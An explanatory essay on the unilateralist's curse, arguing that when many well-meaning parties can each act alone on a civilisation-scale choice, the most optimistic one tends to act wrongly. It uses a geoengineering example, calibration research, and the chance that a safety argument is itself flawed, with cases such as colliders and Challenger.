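# Acting Alone on Choices That Affect All of Humanity: Overconfidence, Moral Uncertainty and the Norms Against It

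## What it means to act alone on a choice for everyone

A *civilisation-scale choice* is one whose effects could reach most or all of humanity and may be impossible to undo, such as whether to cool the planet artificially or publish the recipe for a deadly airborne virus. Nobody is in charge of most such choices. Often several people, companies or governments disagree about whether to act, but any one of them could act alone and so decide for everybody. Philosophers who study this situation ask what a party should do when it honestly thinks acting would be good and most of the others do not. Their answers draw on probability theory, the study of disagreement and the ethics of risk.

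*Unilateral action* means acting on one's own judgment, without the agreement of the others who could act or would be affected. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example from the Cold War. Until the late 1970s, only a handful of governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was letting a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They knew that publication might help other countries build the weapon, but judged the risk acceptable.

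The same three philosophers define a *unilateralist situation* as one in which each member of a group can bring about an initiative, or block it, whatever the others do. They imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Such steps tend to happen too often, even when everyone means well. The philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

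A *spoiler* is a party that can single-handedly block what all the others want. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and his co-authors retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has the same power over its resolutions. A spoiler too may claim to act for the common good. In 2011, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

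Finally, a *shared norm* is a rule, formal or informal, that most of the relevant people accept and expect one another to keep. For example, in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this pause until they met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

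### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues use the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of a lone act that plainly went badly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy settler in Victoria, asked his family in England for some rabbits to hunt on his estate, Barwon Park. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) used historical records and the genes of 187 rabbits to reconstruct what followed. According to a family account, Austin's relatives struggled to find wild rabbits. They took six half-grown ones from nests and added seven grey rabbits that villagers had been keeping in hutches to make up the number. Thirteen animals left England and 24 reached Melbourne on Christmas Day, so they had probably bred on the way. Within three years the "Austin rabbits" numbered in the thousands, and in 1865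 Austin told the local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. The rabbits spread by about 100 kilometres a year. After fifty years they occupied an area thirteen times the size of the species' native range in Spain and Portugal.

Nobody has managed to reverse this. The National Museum of Australia puts the current rabbit population at 150 million or more. Rabbits affect 322 species that Australian law lists as threatened and cost farmers over 200 million Australian dollars a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*.

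Blaming Austin for all this assumes that a single release started the invasion, but an earlier genetic study had argued for several. Alves and colleagues reply that that study had not sampled the European and domestic populations from which Australian rabbits descend. In their own data, 57 of 62 mainland rabbits, from places thousands of kilometres apart, fall into one genetic group, and genetic diversity drops with distance from Barwon Park, as one would expect if the population spread from there. They do allow that other people had already made the country easier to invade by farming sheep and cattle and killing predators.

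Earlier rabbit releases would have given Austin little warning of the invasion. One natural check is the *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions* (Peacock and Abbott, 2013) collected more than 90 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits in Australia before Austin released his. By Alves and colleagues' count, at least 30 per cent of these, or about 27, were releases into the wild, and none had led to an invasion. But the earlier rabbits came mostly from tame stock, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, while Austin's had wild ancestry, which Alves and colleagues think is why his spread. The earlier cases were therefore less comparable than they looked. There were also too few of them to rule out a serious risk. If every release had carried a 5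 per cent chance of an invasion, there would still have been about a one in four chance that none of the 27 caused one.

Austin is a good example of unilateral action, but his case fits less well in scale, norms and motive. His choice changed one continent rather than all of civilisation. No one has pointed to a shared norm that he broke, and *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia* describes a century in which settlers introduced and removed species "with impunity". When he died in 1871, the *Geelong Advertiser* fondly recalled his importing "pheasants, partridges, hares, and other game", in a notice that Obituaries Australia's *Thomas Austin (1815–1871)* reprints. He also wanted sport for himself and his guests, whereas the parties that Bostrom and his co-authors have in mind are trying to serve the common good.

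The records suggest that dozens of other people released rabbits too. The philosophers introduce Thomas Austin as a man who did what many others were in a position to do, which wrongly suggests that the others held back. The evidence for his famous remark that a few rabbits "could do little harm" is also thin. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, cites only a 2007 *National Geographic* article for it in its notes.

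### Twenty states and a moratorium

A clearer case has to be hypothetical, such as one from Bostrom and colleagues. Each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

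Add two things to their story. First, the twenty states have agreed on a moratorium that forbids any release, and they expect one another to keep it. Second, the twentieth state's scientists have looked into the danger that a release would set off a lasting global disaster, and they put the chance at one in a million. The state means well. It wants fewer people to die of heat and hunger, and it expects no special advantage for itself. (With a selfish state there would be an easy explanation of what had gone wrong, and the harder questions would never come up.)

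Each of the nineteen refusals expresses a government's opinion of one proposal, and that opinion can change. The moratorium, however, is a commitment that the other states rely on, and the twentieth state would be breaking it even if half of them had since come to share its view. If cooling instead worked only when all twenty took part, and nineteen were willing, the one state that stayed out would be a spoiler, deciding the matter for everyone.

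A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that states how likely something is. If the scientists' judgment of "one in a million" is sound, then about one out of a million different ventures they rated this way would end in disaster. *Expected value* combines probability with stakes. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the release has a one in a million chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, and that the cooling would otherwise save 100,000 lives. The expected deaths are then 8,000. On these invented figures the release saves about 92,000 lives on balance, and a well-meaning government could understandably find the case compelling. But the result depends on the estimated chance of disaster. If that chance were one in 10,000, the expected deaths would be 800,000, eight times the number of lives saved.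 The break-even point is near one in 80,000. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it assumes that a life lost in a disaster exactly cancels a life saved from a heatwave, which is a value judgment that some people reject. The twentieth state also lacks even a flawed record like Austin's to consult, because no government has ever cooled the planet on purpose.

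### Four complaints

Someone who thinks the twentieth state acts wrongly may have any of four complaints in mind: the state's estimate may be wrong, it may be acting only because it is the most optimistic of the twenty, its values may be wrong, or it may have no right to decide for others. All four are plausible in the story as it stands, so they are easy to confuse. They can be distinguished by changing the story so that only one still applies. The changed versions leave out the moratorium.

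Suppose all twenty states rely on the same climate model, and a programming error makes it put the chance of disaster at one in a million when the true chance is one in a thousand. All twenty favour a release, and the people of the world have voted for it by an overwhelming margin. Their values are sound, no state is an outlier, and nobody is overriding anyone, yet they are about to run a risk a thousand times larger than they think. Bostrom and colleagues make a related distinction in a note to their working paper. A general bias towards optimism can lead even a single party astray with no others around, and they treat that as unrelated to the curse.

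The complaint about optimism holds even if the one-in-a-million figure is exactly right. Twenty equally competent teams have studied the question independently and reached different answers through honest error. Nineteen were too pessimistic and the twentieth was right. But the twentieth state can't distinguish this from a situation in which the other nineteen were about right and its own team made the largest mistake. It is going ahead because its estimate was the most favourable, and a state that habitually does this will do harm on other occasions, whatever happens on this one. The complaint applies even if the state has good values and the world's population has empowered any of the twenty to act on its best judgment.

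To see how values matter separately, suppose all twenty states share an accurate forecast that the release will lengthen human lives and improve harvests but wipe out a great many wild species. The governments and the people who voted in favour know this, but they give wild species no weight. If wild species matter for their own sake, the choice may be bad even though everybody has the facts straight, no state is an outlier and every person alive has agreed. Australia's rabbits are a milder case, in which two people could agree about the damage and still disagree about how bad it was. Environment & Society Portal's *Rabbits in Australia* reports that the rabbits stripped the land of native plants and eroded the soil, but that the public worried more about the economic damage than the environmental loss.

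The remaining question is who has the right to decide. Suppose the twentieth state is right about the risk, the benefits and what matters, and the other nineteen agree with it, so none of them is an outlier. If the twenty go ahead without asking anyone else, they alter the sky for more than 170 other states and billions of people. Many of those people will feel wronged, and proof that the harvests improved would not obviously answer their complaint. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar case, in which three parties could act and two are in favour, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against. They remark that it might seem morally better to count the views of the millions, but they leave the matter open.

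Answering one complaint may not answer the others. Better climate science would not give the twentieth state authority over anyone, nor would holding a world referendum correct the error in the model. Anyone making this decision, or judging the state that made it, therefore needs to consider the questions separately. Is the one-in-a-million figure believable when the reasoning behind it might be mistaken? How much should it count that nineteen others considered the same step and declined? What should the state do about the possibility that it cares about the wrong things? May it expose people to a risk they have not accepted, and if they ought to have a say, who should have it, and by what procedure? If the state works through all of this and still believes that a release would be for the best, it has to decide whether to keep the moratorium anyway, and what, if anything, would justify breaking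 it.

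## Checking a small risk estimate

The twentieth state's case for a release depends on its scientists' estimate that the chance of disaster is one in a million. The scientists may be overconfident, a word that covers three different mistakes, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. *Overestimation* is thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A student who got three quiz questions right and thinks she got five is overestimating. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against other people, as the student would if she thought she came top when half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually measure it by asking people a question, such as how long the Nile is, and having them give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. In the experiments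 that Moore and Healy review, such ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

A state planning a release could overestimate how well the cooling will work, overrate its own scientists, and put too small a margin of error around their risk estimate, a mistake called overprecision. These mistakes need not occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others. Similarly, a government that admits other countries have better climate scientists could still be much too sure of its one-in-a-million estimate. Overprecision matters most here because such a small estimate allows almost no chance that the analysis is wrong.

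### How often confident people are right

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right about 90 per cent of the time when she is 90 per cent sure.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials, the kind of people who might advise the twentieth state. They were at four military colleges, whose students come from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 judgments in all. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely were true a little under 60 per cent of the time, and statements they considered 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were certain,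 answering 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Friedman cites an analysis by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. But he thinks first impressions still matter, because they anchor later analysis and because leaders often decide in a hurry. He also found that officials who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants then gave more cautious and more accurate answers. On average, though, they still did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" to every question.

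The state's estimate would come from scientists, who have more practice than officials at stating their uncertainty. Physicists report a measurement with an error bar, a "plus or minus" figure based on the *standard uncertainty*. If their errors followed the bell curve, two measurements of the same thing would differ by more than one standard uncertainty about a third of the time, and by more than five standard uncertainties less than once in a million comparisons. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, checked this against 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined uncertainty. The table gives his results for particle physics and for seven physical constants, such as the speed of light.

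| Difference greater than | Bell curve | Particle physics | Physical constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard uncertainty | 32% | 41% | 42% |
| 2 standard uncertainties | 4.6% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 standard uncertainties | 0.27% | 7.5% | 14% |
| 5 standard uncertainties | 0.00006% | 2.4% | 7.8% |

The particle physicists' error bars are quite good for small disagreements. Differences of more than one standard uncertainty are only about a quarter more common than they should be, but differences of more than five are over 40,000 times too common. A probability of one in a million falls near the bottom of this table. Scientists who are nearly right about everyday uncertainty may therefore misjudge the probability of very unlikely events by a factor of thousands.

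Bailey attributes the large disagreements mostly to mistakes and to influences that nobody had thought of. During the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, physicists there did not know that local trains were disturbing their measurements. Electric current leaked from the railway line and ran through the collider's vacuum pipe. More data of the same kind would not have removed this error, and the physicists' error bars could not have included it.

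Few physicists take the bell curve literally so far from the centre. Particle physicists require a "five sigma" result before announcing a discovery because weaker results have so often turned out to be wrong. The table also includes Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, and large disagreements are rarer without it. Bailey found much better agreement among six leading national laboratories when they compared standards of mass, length and similar quantities, which suggests that long practice at checking one another's work may help. In chemical analysis, though, the same laboratories did little better than the rest.

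Henrion and Fischhoff had already found in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986) that physicists consistently understated their errors. They compared this to the overconfidence that psychologists find in the laboratory.

The evidence on economists is mixed. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts in which experts were 53 per cent confident but right only 23 per cent of the time. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that professional forecasters estimate their uncertainty fairly accurately for horizons of up to a year and misjudge it only at longer ones. Their accuracy over a year offers little reassurance to a government whose release might cause harm decades later.

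### Is overconfidence partly an illusion?

Some apparent overconfidence would occur even in perfectly rational people. Moore and Healy imagine someone who expects to get five out of ten on a quiz. After taking it she has a rough impression of how it went, but she knows that the impression is unreliable, so she should settle on a number between the two:

expected score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

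The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is larger the less she trusts her impression. If w is a half and she scored two on a hard quiz, her estimate will on average be 3.5, which looks like overconfidence, while if she scored nine on an easy one, it will average seven, which looks like modesty. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *regression to the mean*. Because of it, psychologists who set hard questions will find that people overestimate their scores, whoever they test.

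The choice of questions can also make people seem more overconfident than they are. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that, roughly, people answer general-knowledge questions using clues that usually work, and base their confidence on how often each clue works. Someone might guess that the larger of two cities is the one with the more famous football club. If this works for 80 per cent of all pairs of cities, she is right to be 80 per cent confident. But quiz-setters like surprising answers, so they pick too many of the exceptions, and she seems overconfident even though her clue is as reliable as she thought.

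This theory predicts that overconfidence will disappear or even reverse under other conditions. It also predicts that people's confidence in single answers will differ systematically from their estimate of how many they got right in total. Gigerenzer and colleagues report two experiments that confirm the theory's predictions. It would therefore be worth asking the twentieth state's scientists both how sure they are of this estimate and how many of a large number of similar estimates they would expect to be badly wrong.

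Friedman's statements were not a random sample of the judgments officials make, so their difficulty may well exaggerate the gap. But he also ran an experiment with 280 questions, each written in two opposite versions. Half of the officials might be asked the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chances of the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 per cent. They added up to 110, and exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions. Friedman's choice of questions can't explain this, because the two chances should add up to 100 whichever statement is true. The officials were too ready to accept the statement they were shown. A government that asks its advisers how likely a release is to be safe may well get a more reassuring answer than if it asks how likely a disaster is, so it should ask both.

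Neither reply weakens Bailey's results much. The physicists chose what to measure and set their own error bars, and regression towards an expected score doesn't explain why those bars are too short. Moore and Healy themselves regard overprecision as the most persistent kind of overconfidence.

Still, no calibration study provides a correction for the figure of one in a million, because nobody has made enough predictions of that sort to count the failures. Even the direction of the error is uncertain, since Moore and Healy cite several studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as the risk of being injured in a terrorist attack. To find out whether this estimate is too low, one has to look at the reasoning behind it.

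### The chance that the argument is wrong

When scientists report that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, they mean that this is the chance if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a hidden flaw in the argument may be much greater than one in a billion. If so, the reported figure is a poor guide to the risk.

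Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound. P(X) is the probability of disaster, and P(X|A) is the probability of disaster given that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or flawed, a disaster must happen in one of those two situations, and we can add the probabilities:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one of them multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

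P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

The scientists' report gives only P(X|A). The last product, P(X|not-A) × P(not-A), is the *flawed-argument risk*, the part of the total risk that exists because the safety argument might be wrong.

For the twentieth state, P(X|A) is one in a million. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that its scientists' argument is flawed, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if it is. The first term is then 0.99 in a million and the second, the risk from a flawed argument, is 100 in a million. The total is about 101 in a million, or roughly one in 10,000. With eight billion people at risk, the expected deaths rise from 8,000 to about 808,000. The release would save only 100,000 lives, so it now appears to do far more harm than good, even though nobody has found an error in the science.

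The next table varies the inputs. A release breaks even when the total risk is 12.5 in a million.

| Disaster if argument sound | Argument flawed | Disaster if argument flawed | Total risk per million | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 101 | 808,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 11 | 88,000 |
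| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 16,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 8 million |

Making the scientists' own figure a thousand times smaller lowers the total by less than 1 per cent, because the total depends almost entirely on the two guesses about error. A government that wants to be safer should therefore spend its money on finding mistakes in the argument, since refining a calculation that already gives one in a million is nearly worthless. The result against the release could also easily change. If the argument is ten times more reliable than in the top row, the release becomes the slightly better choice.

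### How often arguments are flawed

To make the guesses less arbitrary, Ord and colleagues break an argument into three parts. The *theory* is the general background science, such as Newton's mechanics. The *model* applies it to the case in hand, which means deciding, for example, which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The *calculation* works out what follows from the model. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are good enough for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

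P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The formula treats mistakes in calculation as independent of the theory and the model. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the whole argument has about a three in a thousand chance of failing.

History has examples of each kind of failure. A theory failed in the nineteenth century, when Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His figure was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A model failed in 1954, when designers at the Los Alamos laboratory expected an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout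 reached the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Examples don't give an error rate, so Ord and colleagues look for one in several fields. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to a statistical model, they would retract 100 to 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

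None of these cases closely resembles a safety assessment. Physicists calculating whether an experiment could destroy the earth have more time than a nurse on a ward, and more people check their work. But their arguments are much longer than a dosage calculation, and journals retract only papers whose flaws someone has noticed. Between one in a thousand and one in a hundred seems a reasonable guess for the chance that a careful but complicated argument is flawed.

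The two inputs must also use the same definition of a flaw. If any slip counts, flawed arguments are common, but most flaws are harmless, so P(X|not-A) must be small. If only mistakes that overturn the conclusion count, flaws are much rarer but more dangerous. Combining a high error rate from the broad definition with a high chance of disaster from the narrow one exaggerates the risk. The 11 per cent figure, for instance, would be a bad choice for P(not-A) in the table above.

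### Igniting the air and swallowing the earth

Before exploding the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, the physicists of the Manhattan Project considered whether its heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set off a reaction that would spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than they believed it did. They concluded that a self-spreading reaction was unlikely, but they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended more work.

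Their generous assumption about nitrogen protected them against getting one number wrong, but it offered less protection if they had left out some process altogether. Ord and colleagues warn that choosing cautious numbers for any risk estimate does not make it robust to a mistake in the theory, model or calculation. Nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory did leave out an important reaction in its calculations for the Castle Bravo test.

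Suppose, for illustration, that the ignition argument had a one in a hundred chance of such an omission, and that an omission had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. The risk to the world's more than two billion people would have been at least one in 100,000. The air didn't catch fire, but that is little evidence of whether the figure is right, because a gamble with those odds nearly always turns out well.

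More recently, some people worried that particle colliders could destroy the earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert every atom it touched into more of itself. The usual reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have long caused similar collisions without destroying the moon or the stars. But the products of those collisions usually fly off at great speed, whereas those from a collider could be slow enough to do harm. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz addressed this problem by considering collisions in open space, whose products would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars. If strangelets were dangerous, those stars would explode. The three physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to conclude that the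 danger was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk that Dar and his co-authors calculated. The possibility of a flaw would then add more risk than they calculated, unless the chance of disaster given a flawed argument was below about one in 1.5 million.

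The safety case did turn out to have a serious flaw that the experts had overlooked. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even in a universe where planets often blew up, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one that hadn't. They repaired the argument using a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The corrected argument was more reassuring than the old one. This episode is therefore good evidence that P(not-A) is not tiny, but no evidence that P(X|not-A) is large.

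The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments against this, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. According to several physical theories, such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and then the charged black holes that cosmic rays produce would already have got stuck in the earth and destroyed it. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the earth than it will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

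Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it was enough. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and disaster followed had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and wanted a group from several disciplines to look into it.

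A physicist could answer that the further argument isn't hard to find. Even if the safety report contains a mistake, the collider could make a black hole only if gravity at very short distances were much stronger than standard physics implies. This is a fair reply, but the assessment should include it, with its own allowance for error, before anyone relies on it.

### What a second argument is worth

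Suppose the twentieth state obtains a second argument for safety that also has a one in a hundred chance of being flawed. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the chance of disaster in that case is still one in a hundred, the total risk falls from 101 in a million to about 2 in a million, and the expected deaths fall to about 16,000.

The benefit of a second argument depends almost entirely on its independence from the first. If half of the flaws that would invalidate one argument would also invalidate the other, the total risk is still about 51 in a million, or roughly 400,000 expected deaths. A second team that runs the same climate model offers no protection against a fault in that model. Even separate laboratories influence one another. Bailey found that physicists' measurements agree better when they are close together in time,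 which implies that shared methods or expectations affect the results. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one that physicists now accept. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that scientists approach the question through different theories and models. They also recommend that one team try to show that the danger is real, since people who hope for a particular answer are more likely to build a model that gives it.

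### The shuttle managers and their engineers

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people disagreed about a small risk and later events showed who was closer. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers told the commission investigating the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers for the commission, and they put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle flights and lost two. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure had been right.

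A little doubt about the managers' reasoning is enough to get from one number to the other. If there had been a 10 per cent chance that their reasoning was flawed, and a 10 per cent chance of losing a shuttle if it was, the risk would have been 1 in 100. In *Challenger*'s case the flaw was real, and engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then gave in to pressure from NASA.

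The twentieth state can't check its risk estimate by carrying out 135 releases and counting the disasters. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a method of estimating risk on smaller and more common events. Volcanoes also put sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, so the state's scientists can check whether their climate model reproduces what happened after large eruptions. This test can expose a flaw in the model without a release, but if the model passes, the scientists still know rather little about a release that lasts for decades.

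### Objections

Doubt about an argument could lower a risk as well as raise it. Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not-A) × [P(X|not-A) − P(X|A)]

The total is higher than the scientists' figure whenever disaster is more likely if their argument is flawed than if it is sound. If their figure is one in a million, nearly any guess about the flawed case will be higher. If they had put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, and it was only 1 per cent in the flawed case, allowing for error would reduce the total slightly, to 9.9 per cent. So the objection is correct in general but rarely helps someone who claims that a risk is tiny.

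This point has more force when applied to the alternatives. The nineteen states that decided against a release may also be relying on a flawed argument that the world can get through the coming warming without a catastrophe. If cooling would prevent such a catastrophe, a fair comparison has to include the risk that the argument for doing nothing is flawed. A spoiler who blocks a useful project because it might go wrong has a duty to the others to make the same calculation.

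Another worry is that the doubt never ends, because any argument about the reliability of an argument may itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that this applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that we should take the scientists' figure at face value. For the twentieth state, the risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 101, or about 11 in a million. That is still eleven times the original estimate, although on these numbers it is just low enough for the release to go ahead. Strong doubt about the method therefore reduces the correction without removing it. The risk from a flawed argument only has to become small compared with what is at stake, and independent arguments can achieve that.

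P(X|not-A) is the weakest part of the method. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it, which leaves the method open to the objection that it only replaces one invented number with another. Price argues, about risk assessment in general, that experts usually have to derive probabilities from rough and contested judgments, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. Ignoring P(X|not-A) in effect sets its value at one in a million or less.

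One way to roughly estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is to ask what chance would have seemed reasonable before anyone made the argument, since we would be roughly back there if it failed. We can also calculate how low that chance must be for the twentieth state's release to save lives on balance. If the chance of a flaw is one in a hundred, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about one in 870. The state's scientists can try to defend that claim and others can attack it, which is more useful than arguing about whether the true risk is exactly 101 in a million.

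One objection to giving tiny probabilities of enormous disasters this much weight is that it might rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, and the two risks cancel out. This answers the objection for pencils but not for a collider or a sulphate release, where people can describe how the disaster would happen. In those cases, we still have to decide how small a probability is small enough.

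Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it. He was arguing against commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, who dismissed the idea that artificial intelligence might threaten humanity's existence. He calls the objection from tiny probabilities reasonable, but thinks that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are very far from tiny. This answers the objection only for risks like AI. It gives no rule for what to do when respected experts put the chance of extinction at one in a trillion. Price also acknowledges that major figures in AI disagree about whether the danger is serious.

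The twentieth state can't rely on the objection in any case, because a risk of one in 10,000 isn't tiny by the standards people already apply to much smaller disasters. Price notes that there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, there would be about ten such accidents every day.

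## Correcting for being the one who would go ahead

Suppose the twentieth state has followed the advice so far. Other scientists have looked for mistakes in its argument, a second argument supports the first, and the state still expects a release to save about 92,000 lives on balance. It now has to consider that nineteen other governments could have gone ahead with a release and chose not to. When more parties are able to act alone, it is more likely that whoever goes ahead has made a mistake, even if all of them are careful and honest.

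### One mistake is enough

Bostrom and colleagues show this with a simple model. Let V be the true value of an initiative, which is positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Each of N parties can bring it about. None of them knows V, so each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error d. A party goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, meaning that knowing one party's error wouldn't help predict another's.

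If V is negative, a party wrongly acts when its error is larger than −V, because the error then turns a negative number into a positive one. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each party then has a probability F(−V) of rightly holding back. Nothing happens only if all N of them hold back, which has probability F(−V)^N. So:

P(at least one party wrongly acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N

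Suppose that a release would cause a net loss of 100,000 lives, and that one unit of value is 100,000 lives, so V = −1. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 100,000 lives of the truth. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single state would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens with more parties and with worse initiatives.

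| Parties able to act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

No party in this model is selfish or biased, and each is as likely to be too gloomy about the release as too hopeful. But nineteen correct refusals can't cancel one mistaken release, so the highest estimate determines whether the release happens. With twenty states, the average of their estimates would typically be wrong by only about 0.2 units, but the highest estimate is on average 1.9 units above the truth. A general bias towards pessimism would lower the risk. But in the notes to their earlier draft, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrongful act still approaches certainty as N grows, unless no party could ever make a mistake large enough to cause one.

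The same lopsidedness helps when the initiative is good. If V = +1 and five parties can each act alone, the chance that all five wrongly hold back is about one in 10,000. The effect is reversed for spoilers, any one of whom can block an initiative. If the cooling would save 100,000 lives but needs all twenty states to agree, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one wrongly blocks it.

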